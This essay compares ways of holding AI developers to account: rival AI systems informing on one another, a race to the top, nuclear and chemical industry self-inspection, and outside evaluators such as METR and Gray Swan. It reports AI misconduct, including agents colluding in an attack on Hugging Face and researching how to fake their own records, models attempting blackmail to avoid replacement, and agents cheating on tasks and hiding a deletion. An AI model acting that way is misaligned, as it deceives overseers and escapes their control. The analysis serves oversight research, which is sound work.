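| **Rivals** | AI systems | AI companies |
| **What has to be visible** | Misconduct | Good practices |
| **Who responds** | Other AI systems, customers and hosts | Recruits, customers and the press |
| **Main incentive** | Avoiding exposure, or being paid for exposing others | Attracting staff and business |
| **Balance of power** | Needs rivals of similar strength | Works best with a responsible leader |

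The table of two developers at the start shows how a reward compares with a penalty. Two careful developers get 3 each, and two careless ones get 2 each. If only one is careless, it gets 4 and the careful one gets 0. Now suppose that recruits and customers prefer the more careful company, which moves an amount *b* from the careless developer to the careful one:

- Against a careful rival, cutting precautions pays 4 − *b*. That is worse than the 3 for taking care if *b* is above 1.
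- Against a careless rival, taking care pays *b*. That is better than the 2 for cutting precautions only if *b* is above 2.

These are the same thresholds as for a penalty. A developer that wants to start a race to the top therefore needs a larger reward than one that joins later. The two methods differ when both developers are careless. An inspector could penalize both, but recruits have no careful developer to prefer, so neither developer loses anything.

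The proposals also need different balances of power. Brin's systems can check one another only if none becomes much stronger than the rest. Amodei wants a responsible company to lead, but if it pulls too far ahead, its competitors can no longer hold it to account. Some people at Anthropic seem comfortable with that prospect. The Week's *Anthropic* (2026) cites a former employee's statement in *The Washington Post* that many staff think it is "responsible" for the company to acquire more power, because they believe they are building AI for everyone's benefit.

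### If the rivals collude

AI systems might agree to hide one another's misconduct. On the web page for his book *AiLIEN MINDS*, Brin acknowledges that they can cooperate against people, writing that they "collude and manipulate for advantage" when they can act for themselves. He also quotes Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who expects millions of agents to start working together.

Brin proposes giving each system a reason to inform on the others. This could work well against a large conspiracy. If each member independently has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, a plot by two systems has about a 90 percent chance of staying secret, while a plot by 100 has less than a 1 percent chance. However, 100 copies of the same model may reason alike. If they all make the same choice, the plot still has a 95 percent chance of staying secret.

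This supports Brin's view that AI systems need to be separate individuals, but registering copies under different names would not be enough to make them separate. The attack on Hugging Face shows why that matters, because the agents ran on only two models and many of them joined forces even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them. The test does not refute Brin's scheme, since OpenAI designed it to measure hacking ability, not to reward agents for reporting one another, but it does show that separating agents is difficult in practice.

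AI systems that expected to seize control of the world's computers could promise one another far more than people would offer an informer. But each would have to trust the others to share the gains afterwards, and any distrust among them may be the best protection Brin's scheme has.

Companies can collude as well, without a formal agreement. With only a few frontier developers, each might avoid criticizing the others' precautions so that the others don't criticize its own. They might also all decide against an expensive new safety practice because they see that competitors would quickly match it, leaving nobody with a lasting advantage. Recruits can break such an understanding if they care enough about safety to choose a smaller company or leave the industry. Critics with no stake in any developer can also speak up, but they need access to information from inside the companies.

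### If the rivals share a blind spot

Rivals that are willing to expose one another may still all miss the same problem. Suppose each of three AI inspectors misses 20 percent of dangerous behaviour. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.8 percent of that behaviour will get past all three. But if half of each inspector's misses come from a blind spot they all share, about 10 percent will get past all three, and adding more inspectors with the same blind spot will hardly help.

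Having separate companies does not necessarily solve this problem, because they train models on much of the same text and use similar methods, so their models may have the same weaknesses. A race to the top might make it worse, because if every developer adopts the most admired safety technique, they will all share its flaws.

In the document it filed before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned that flaws in current models could also carry over into later versions of Claude "in ways that may be difficult to detect or remediate" (quoted in Carpenter, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO statement*). A model trained with help from its predecessor might be a poor judge of flaws they share.

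One reply is that developers could measure the overlap by planting known faults in test systems and seeing whether different inspectors miss the same ones. They could then choose inspectors with different weaknesses. This would work for the kinds of fault that people think to plant. Brin hopes rivals will also discover kinds that nobody has imagined, but they could all miss these if they share a blind spot.

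### If the first failure is the last

Brin's historical examples all involve systems that survived many failures. A court can convict an innocent person and later overturn the verdict, and a market can recover from a fraud. If an AI system permanently escaped human control, there might be no later chance to apply the lesson, so rivals would have to prevent the escape.

Brin expects rival AI systems to act early, since he wants to reward them for discovering plots as well as completed crimes. AI inspectors working at the same speed as the system they watch would have a better chance of discovering a plot than a human committee would. But his proposal requires the rivals to be roughly equal, and recursive self-improvement could end that equality quickly. If one system improved itself for several months while its rivals did not, the rivals might no longer understand what it was doing.

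It may be hard to tell when this is happening. In another passage that Carpenter quotes, Anthropic warns investors that it may not notice a significant acceleration in its development "until after it has occurred". Brin's scheme would therefore be safer with a limit on how fast any one system could improve, though Brin distrusts regulation. A waiting period like the one Amodei proposes would give rivals time to catch up with a new model before that model helped build the next one.

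Amodei's original strategy has a similar weakness, because it spreads the best existing practices whether or not they are good enough. If nobody yet knows how to control a much more capable model, every company could copy the most careful developer and still fail. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small, but Mowshowitz complains that he asserts this more than he argues for it. Amodei no longer relies on the race to the top alone and now thinks developers must also slow down.

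### If rivals reward the appearance of safety

Recruits and customers can reward only what they see, and publishing a safety policy is much easier than making a model safe. For example, most of the safety frameworks that other companies published after Anthropic's scored poorly in Stelling and colleagues' assessment.

Expensive choices are better evidence of sincerity. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's claims that Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control. A company that cared only about appearances would be less likely to give up that much business. But outsiders still have to take Anthropic's word for why it acted, and even a sincere decision to give up business may not be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

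#### The November 2026 statement

On November 18, 2026, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public.

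The signatories included the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, several campaigners for a pause, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed up AI. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, also signed. More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, said the signatories disagreed about nearly everything else but were all wary of a company that equates its own power with the good of humanity.

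According to Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, the center made three more specific charges. It said that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, dropped its promise to pause, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The second charge is accurate. Anthropic had reasons for dropping the promise, but some people had joined the company because of it.

The first charge is about the tension Amodei admits. A company can sincerely fear self-improving AI and still try to lead, if it expects to use the lead to take more care. But CA23 predicts that Anthropic's lead will be less than a month, which would leave very little time for safety research. Under its present policy, Anthropic promises to delay on the basis of its lead only if it is clearly well ahead, so a lead that small might never trigger a delay.

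The statement is an example of outsiders trying to hold a developer accountable, and investors do not seem to have minded. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion, the most any company has ever raised by going public. The statement was published only the day before, probably too late to affect the price much, so this is weak evidence about what investors would do if they learned of a serious danger earlier.

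#### The leaked bill

Criticism had a clearer effect in October 2026, after a draft AI bill by Anthropic leaked. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that the company promised to revise it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the draft was not clearly better than having no new federal law, because it would have overridden so much state law. By the end of November, Amodei was proposing to let states go further than a federal law in most areas. He may have had other reasons, but the sequence suggests that the criticism worked.

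Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, describes Anthropic as suddenly on the defensive despite its long-standing reputation for safety. Critics had influence because Anthropic could lose that reputation, but they could object only because someone had leaked the draft bill. A race to the top works much less well if a company can choose which of its actions people see.

Going public may also weaken the pressure from employees. *The Week* reports that nearly all of Anthropic's 5,300 staff are now millionaires, which gives many of the people who joined for its safety practices a large financial interest in its growth. It cites a *Bloomberg* columnist who compares the company to Facebook, which kept invoking its mission of connecting people after it went public in 2012 while introducing harmful ways to keep them scrolling.

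Attacking the company that talks most about safety raises another difficulty. The statement's introduction says that Anthropic's rivals are also racing, but criticizes Anthropic for presenting itself as different. If companies draw more criticism for making such claims than for staying silent, others may promise less. But recruits learn very little from claims that nobody challenges.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic can be the best available company and still not be good enough. Amodei's example of the job candidates cannot settle whether Anthropic is good enough, because candidates comparing offers can reward the most careful company but cannot reward any company for meeting a standard that none of them meets.

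## Firms inspecting firms in nuclear power, chemicals and pollution auditing

An industry can write a common standard for its members instead of relying on job candidates to reward careful companies. American nuclear utilities and chemical companies each did so after a disaster. The utilities also sent inspectors to check on one another, while the chemical companies at first let each member judge itself. Four economists later ran an experiment in India on what makes hired inspectors tell the truth.

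### How nuclear utilities inspect one another

In 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential commission called for strict government standards and said the industry must also set and police its own. That December the nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit organisation they fund. Its board consists mainly of their chief executives.

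The utilities supported the institute because an accident at one company would hurt all of them. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other*. The shared risk gave each utility a reason to send people to check on safety at the others.

Another presidential commission, on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, studied the institute as a model for oil companies. Its chapter *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) describes an inspection that each nuclear site undergoes every two years:

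1. INPO assembles a team of about 20. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that one inspection.
2. The team spends two weeks studying data from the site and two weeks there. Inspectors examine maintenance, engineering and training, and watch operators work in a simulator. INPO discourages checklists because they tempt people to tick boxes.
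3. The inspectors take a week to write their report and perhaps another to review it with INPO's president.
4. The plant replies with a plan for fixing each problem. INPO follows weak plants more closely and arranges help from other utilities.

INPO gives each site a score from 1, the best, to 4, which indicates significant operational problems. Only the utilities' chief executives and site managers see the results. When INPO passes on a lesson to other plants, it removes the name of the site. A bad score therefore doesn't drive away a utility's customers, but it embarrasses the chief executive in front of peers whose companies would suffer from an accident. In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said that "CEO involvement is the key."

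INPO defends the secrecy by arguing that staff would be less candid if outsiders could read the reports. But secrecy also prevents the public from telling whether the inspectors are too lenient. Amodei's race to the top, by contrast, depends on publicity.

#### The penalties behind the inspections

Besides the threat of embarrassment, INPO's evaluations affect what members pay for insurance, according to its own account in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in 2026 by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors. Insurance alone could not make utilities bear the full cost of a disaster, because a 1957 law caps their liability at the most insurance the industry can buy, as *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains.

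A utility that ignores its peers faces a stronger threat from the NRC, which has the power to close its plant. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO meets the NRC four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that by 2000 INPO had twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

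### Are reactors safer because of it?

American reactors have become more reliable. A year after Three Mile Island they ran about 60 percent of the time, and by 2010 the figure had been above 90 percent for three years. At the end of 2024 the median on a similar measure was above 93 percent, and workers' radiation doses and industrial accident rates were near their lowest ever. But sudden reactor shutdowns, known as scrams, became more frequent in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record-low years. The industry is also struggling to halve the number of significant failures from its 2021 level, as it aims to do.

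It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every company licensed to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it continuously, so there are no non-members to compare. The NRC and insurers also inspect the same plants. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Jeff Place of INPO gives the utilities' own staff most of the credit and lists an insurer and two other industry bodies among those that helped. Utilities also earn more when their reactors run longer, so they had a reason to fix many faults even without INPO.

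These figures are also a poor guide to the chance of a catastrophe. BP reported that its injuries and spills had fallen by about 75 percent in the ten years to 2009. During those years an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people, and in April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon blowout killed 11 more. Investigators of the refinery explosion found that BP's managers had measured and rewarded the prevention of personal injuries but given too little attention to the hazards that could destroy a plant.

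Meltdowns are too rare to show whether inspections make them less likely. If inspections halved each reactor's yearly chance of a meltdown from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000, a country with 100 reactors would expect one meltdown every 100 years instead of one every 50. Forty-five years of records would not be enough to distinguish between those rates.

INPO probably helped, because its inspectors know the work, stay long enough to find problems and can bring in a regulator. This judgement rests on how the scheme operates, since the statistics would look much the same if the NRC and the utilities' own managers deserved nearly all the credit.

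### Responsible Care, a scheme without penalties

The chemical industry had a similar motive. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In industry polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies. Lenox (2004) observes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that a whole industry often suffers when firms fail to regulate themselves.

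The main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted Responsible Care in 1989. Its roughly 180 member companies had to accept ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes did not specify what results companies had to achieve. For example, a company could meet a requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices.

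Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and the association required no outside check. It could expel a company that persistently broke the rules, but by 2000 it had never done so. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law also limited how far the members could punish one another.

A scheme like this can fail in two ways, and in both, membership makes a company look better than it is. A careless company may join to hide among careful ones, which economists call adverse selection. Or a company may join sincerely but then do little because nobody checks, which they call moral hazard.

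#### Comparing members with non-members

King and Lenox could test Responsible Care more directly than anyone could test INPO, because many chemical companies had not joined. They used the reports on toxic chemical releases that American factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the companies were members after the programme began.

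They first weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. Then they predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. Finally, they averaged the results for each company's plants and compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

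The companies that joined Responsible Care tended to be large and well known, but also dirtier than others in the same line of business. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. Members' emissions fell too, so someone who looked only at those might have concluded that the program was working.

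The safest conclusion is that members did not improve faster than non-members. The evidence does not prove that joining made companies worse. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, though this is a weak test because it relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier.

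King and Lenox offer a more favourable interpretation, that the programme may have drawn public attention to non-members and pushed them to improve. Also, their data cover routine pollution, not the risk of another disaster like Bhopal, so members might have become better at preventing accidents without the data showing it.

The oil spill commission took a more favourable view of Responsible Care. It cited an analysis that attributed the programme's success to executives of leading firms urging others at industry meetings to follow the codes. This peer pressure may have changed how companies organised their safety work. But if it had much effect on emissions, members should have cut theirs more than companies that never attended those meetings.

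By 2002 the association had tightened the programme by replacing the old codes with a new management system and requiring outside verification of a new security programme, according to the industry's reply to the research in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a government report crediting his and Lenox's work with helping to improve Responsible Care. He concludes that effective schemes need impartial checks and outside pressure, from either campaigners or the threat of government regulation.

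#### Why the nuclear scheme was stronger

The nuclear and chemical industries both feared that one company's accident would ruin everyone's reputation, so that fear cannot explain why their self-regulation schemes differed. King and Lenox cite three advantages that Rees saw in the nuclear industry: it had fewer companies, regulation limited competition between them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could punish a utility that did not cooperate. They add that a trade association worried about its reputation can try to change public opinion instead of reducing the danger.

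The table of two developers at the start supports the same conclusion. Careless members of Responsible Care faced little chance of detection and almost no penalty, so their expected loss was close to zero. INPO raised the chance of detection, and the NRC and insurers supplied the penalty.

### Paying auditors to tell the truth

Outside checks do not help if the person checking has a reason to lie. An auditor whom a company chooses and pays has a conflict of interest, because the auditor may lose next year's business by writing a harsh report. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

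Since 1996, highly polluting factories in Gujarat have had to hire auditors to measure their emissions three times a year. The regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports, and an audit firm could not work for the same factory for more than three years in a row. Yet factories and auditors told researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Taking the measurements cost much more than that, so some auditors were evidently making up their figures.

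The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups for two years:

| | Usual system (240 factories) | Reformed system (233 factories) |
|---|---|---|
| **Who chose the auditor** | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| **Who paid** | The factory | A central fund |
| **Fee per audit** | About $480 on average | About $900 |
| **Re-checks** | None that auditors knew of | 20 percent of readings, unannounced |
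| **Bonus for accuracy** | None | In the second year |
| **Readings falsely reported as legal** | 29 percent | About 5 percent |

Staff from engineering colleges did the re-checks, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 50 percent more per audit than the least accurate quarter.

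Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust, but re-checks found that 59 percent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent across all pollutants.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution under the reformed one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring more honest people. Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each part of the reform contributed, because they introduced most of it as a package. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect.

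#### What the factories did

Truthful reports also led factories to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. A few extremely dirty factories in the other group account for part of this difference, and capping the highest readings shrinks it by almost half. Most of the reduction was in water pollution.

Almost all of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. This is probably because honest audits made detection more likely for every factory, but only the worst polluters were likely to face severe penalties. According to the regulator's records, when a factory exceeded a limit by less than half, the regulator threatened to close it or cut off its power in under 10 percent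 of cases. When pollution was more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70 percent.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of about $7,300. They warn that the effects might fade after two years if the people doing the re-checks began to collude with the auditors.

### What AI developers could copy

The arrangement for paying inspectors is the easiest part to copy. AI developers could pay into a common fund and let an independent body choose who evaluates each of them. INPO is similar in that its members fund it jointly and no single utility can dismiss it for giving a low score. Changing evaluators every year might not be best. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs, and a frontier developer's systems are at least as complicated as a set of accounts.

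AI developers also resemble nuclear utilities in that there are only a few of them (INPO has 22 members). Members of a small group can notice when one company does less than its share, whereas a careless chemical company could hide among well over a hundred others. AI developers also employ many of the people who best understand frontier models, just as utilities employ people who know how to run a reactor. Governments struggle to match private salaries for such specialists, which is one reason to borrow inspectors from the industry.

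#### Inspectors from competing companies

Borrowing inspectors from other companies is much harder when the companies compete. American nuclear utilities rarely sought the same customers, so letting one utility's engineers study another's plant posed little commercial risk. A researcher on loan from OpenAI to inspect Anthropic might see training methods that OpenAI could use within weeks. Developers would probably hide their most valuable work from such inspectors, and that work may include the most dangerous models.

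Competition also changes inspectors' incentives. An inspector from another utility gains when the plant fixes its problems, since an accident would hurt both companies. A rival AI developer might gain more by exposing a problem publicly and winning the other company's customers. It would then search harder for faults, as Brin hopes, but the company under inspection would have less reason to be candid.

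A catastrophe would hurt every AI company, but smaller accidents seem to do much less damage to the industry as a whole. Anthropic raised a record sum from investors four months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Investors may have expected Anthropic to be more careful than OpenAI, but it is still hard to imagine them rushing to buy shares in a nuclear utility four months after Three Mile Island. If AI companies do not expect a competitor's accident to hurt them financially, they have less reason to pay for one another's inspections.

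#### Hazards that are harder to measure

The re-checks in Gujarat worked because two teams could measure the same chimney and compare numbers. A second team of AI evaluators could similarly check a model's abilities by repeating a test on a stored copy. This would catch an evaluator who invented results or left out bad ones. It would not reveal a danger that neither team knew how to test for, and nobody can measure misalignment as reliably as a laboratory measures soot.

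Auditors scheduled their visits in advance, so factories could also prepare for them. A manager might switch on the pollution controls just for the day. Unannounced visits reduce this problem for factories, but an AI model that can detect a test may behave well during it even if its developer had no warning.

INPO's two-year inspection cycle would also be too slow. A reactor changes little in that time, while an AI developer may train several new models. OpenAI's agents worked together for months before they attacked Hugging Face, so a visit every two years could have missed the whole episode. Inspectors would need to stay inside the company, as Amodei proposes, or return whenever it trained a new model.

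#### A regulator with the power to act

Developers also lack a regulator like the NRC, which sorts reactors into five performance categories and requires any in the lowest to shut down. In its 2026 assessment, the NRC placed no reactors in the bottom three categories. American officials forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, but they used an export rule, not a safety standard backed by regular inspections. Amodei's proposed law would give the government a power closer to the NRC's.

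The oil spill commission thought that self-policing could support government regulation but never replace it. One of its examples was a voluntary programme, begun in 2004, that let large investment banks assess their own risks. The head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversaw the programme, ended it during the financial crisis in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed". The banks resembled AI companies more closely than the utilities did, because they faced fierce competition and took risks that outsiders found hard to judge.

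Many researchers are more hopeful about learning from nuclear power. *Catastrophic Liability* calls nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews proposals that would make developers show that their risks are below a set limit and report near misses, as nuclear operators do. These proposals borrow mainly from government regulation of reactors. They could work even if AI companies never trusted one another enough to exchange inspectors, provided regulators could work out what to measure.

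The nuclear and chemical industries both organised themselves only after a disaster. Three Mile Island frightened the utilities but didn't put them out of business, so they had time to build an institute and improve it over decades. The attack on Hugging Face could be a similar warning for AI developers, who may have much less time to act on it.

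## Outside evaluators, rival testing and the White House Accord

Several kinds of outsiders have begun to check AI developers' work, although the industry has no inspectorate like the nuclear industry's. These outsiders differ in how much access they have and how freely they can discuss what they find.

| Who checks | What they can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Rival developers, in a 2025 exercise | Each other's released models, with some safeguards relaxed | Their own results |
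| Gray Swan, a security company | Released models | All its results |
| METR, a non-profit working inside Anthropic | Internal data, tools and staff | Its conclusions, after Anthropic's redactions |
| Auditors promised to the White House | Not yet known | Not yet known |

None of them can stop a model. That decision stays with the developer unless the government steps in, as it did in June 2026.

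### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their results that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Customers could already use all six. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its models so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

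Anthropic mostly used simulated situations. In some, another AI system played a user who wanted help with something harmful. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated much more readily than o3 or the Claude models, even when the simulated user asked about biological weapons or was planning a terrorist attack. In other tests, a model learned that its operators were about to replace it and had a chance to prevent this, and models from both companies sometimes tried blackmail.

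OpenAI found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting some jailbreaks. The Claude models declined up to 70 percent of factual questions designed to catch invented answers. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of these questions and got more wrong.

The exercise is modest evidence that rivals can judge each other fairly. Anthropic reported that o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as its own models, even though this finding did not serve its commercial interest. Each company also had tests that the other lacked, so the exercise covered a wider range of questions than either would have asked alone.

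But both companies had agreed to take part, and neither had much to lose, because the models were already on sale and OpenAI had released GPT-5, which the exercise did not cover, before the results came out. The comparisons were also rough, because a company that has used a test for months while developing its own models may have fixed the faults that the test detects, which makes a rival's models look worse.

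A developer can also withdraw a rival's access. Shortly before the results appeared, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI staff of breaking the terms of use. Anthropic said OpenAI could still use Claude for safety tests, but this access was at Anthropic's discretion.

A company can test a rival's product without an invitation if the product is on public sale. Amazon's warning about a jailbreak reportedly led to the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The warning had far more effect than the 2025 exercise because Amazon took it to a government that was willing to act.

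### Gray Swan's public comparison

On December 1, 2026, Gray Swan began publishing side-by-side safety results for models from many developers. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has 17 benchmarks and covers 78 models. The company keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train on them.

One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

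The test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. It has tested 20 models in this way, including these seven:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
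| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. But the rates for Google's three models in the table range from 8 to 63 percent, so a model's developer is a poor guide to how it behaves. A customer choosing an agent to manage shared files would learn more from this table than from any developer's safety framework.

Comparisons like this provide evidence from outside the companies, which Amodei's race to the top has lacked. They also give a developer near the bottom of a public ranking a clear target for improvement. But the developer may try to improve its ranking without fixing the underlying behavior. Its model could learn to behave well in situations that look like Gray Swan's tests and continue cheating elsewhere.

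Rankings can also make an inadequate model look safe. On Gray Swan's test of safeguards against helping with chemical weapons, a single attempt to get past them succeeds 1.4 percent of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent of the time with Gemini 4 Neon. Astra is clearly better, but if each attempt has the same independent chance of success, an attacker who makes 50 attempts will still succeed at least once about 51 percent of the time, compared with about 95 percent for Neon.

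Gray Swan finds some of its attacks through public competitions, in which people try to break models without knowing which ones they are attacking. It has held 19 since September 2024 and paid out more than $1 million in prizes. In the latest, in November 2026, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Brin wants to reward AI systems for exposing one another's faults, and these competitions give people a similar incentive.

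The tracker covers only released models, so it could not have warned anyone about the unreleased model that took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Only someone inside a company can examine what it does before a release. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has done more of this work than most. Its first visits were short. METR's *Updates* list a March 2026 report by an employee who had spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found several new weaknesses. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee did the same at OpenAI, and METR published similar results in October. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses affecting systems in use, but METR has not confirmed this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models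 About Twice as Fast* (2026).

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much such visits depend on the host. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI decided which dates they could examine. They could not examine earlier incidents during training or the company's own investigation. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited the team back twice. The second time, it provided a fuller set of records after the investigators had pointed out that the first was incomplete.

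Despite the limits on their visit, the investigators found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and had researched how to fake or delete the records of their own actions. The investigators also corrected OpenAI's account of why the attack happened.

#### The terms of METR's access to Anthropic

On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a longer arrangement. The company had started to give a METR team access like an employee's, as Amodei had promised in September. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment, desks and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

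METR may publish what it finds about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto publication. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed. But EconoTimes notes that Anthropic decides what falls into each category.

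Anthropic does not pay METR for this work. METR refuses donations from AI companies and their employees, and relies on funding from individuals, charities and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, according to *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. METR does not seem to be short of money, having raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

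Anthropic does not pay its evaluator, which fixes part of the problem that the Gujarat trial exposed. But Anthropic still chose the evaluator, and nobody independent re-checks the results.

#### Accenture, SecureBio and Hugging Face

Anthropic also uses the consulting firm Accenture and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, as evaluators. Anthropic says an evaluator should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture meets that standard less clearly than METR because it has had a commercial partnership with Anthropic since December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude, so a critical report could hurt Accenture's own sales. But Accenture can supply far more people than a small non-profit.

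Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face, which has its own interests. Hugging Face distributes models that compete with Claude, and it knows how a failure of control at a developer can affect outsiders. EconoTimes reports that its policy chief, Irene Solaiman, thinks access alone does not make an evaluation credible. Evaluators also need expertise and consistent methods. To repeat a test, they may need the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and developers guard most closely. They also have to test the software around a model, because good software can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

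Other developers have moved more slowly. Altman praised the idea of embedded evaluators in September, but by mid-October OpenAI had not announced any plan to bring them in, IT之家 reported.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed result so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much faster the company is improving its models and how much of the speedup comes from AI. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI within the company.

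METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where someone can state the goal clearly and grade the result. Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and that its team was not unanimous.

Part of the evidence comes from an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks:

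- **Main analysis.** Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8.
- **Other assumptions.** Depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, the estimate falls anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9. Most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.
- **All developers.** When METR includes other companies' models, the estimate drops to 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

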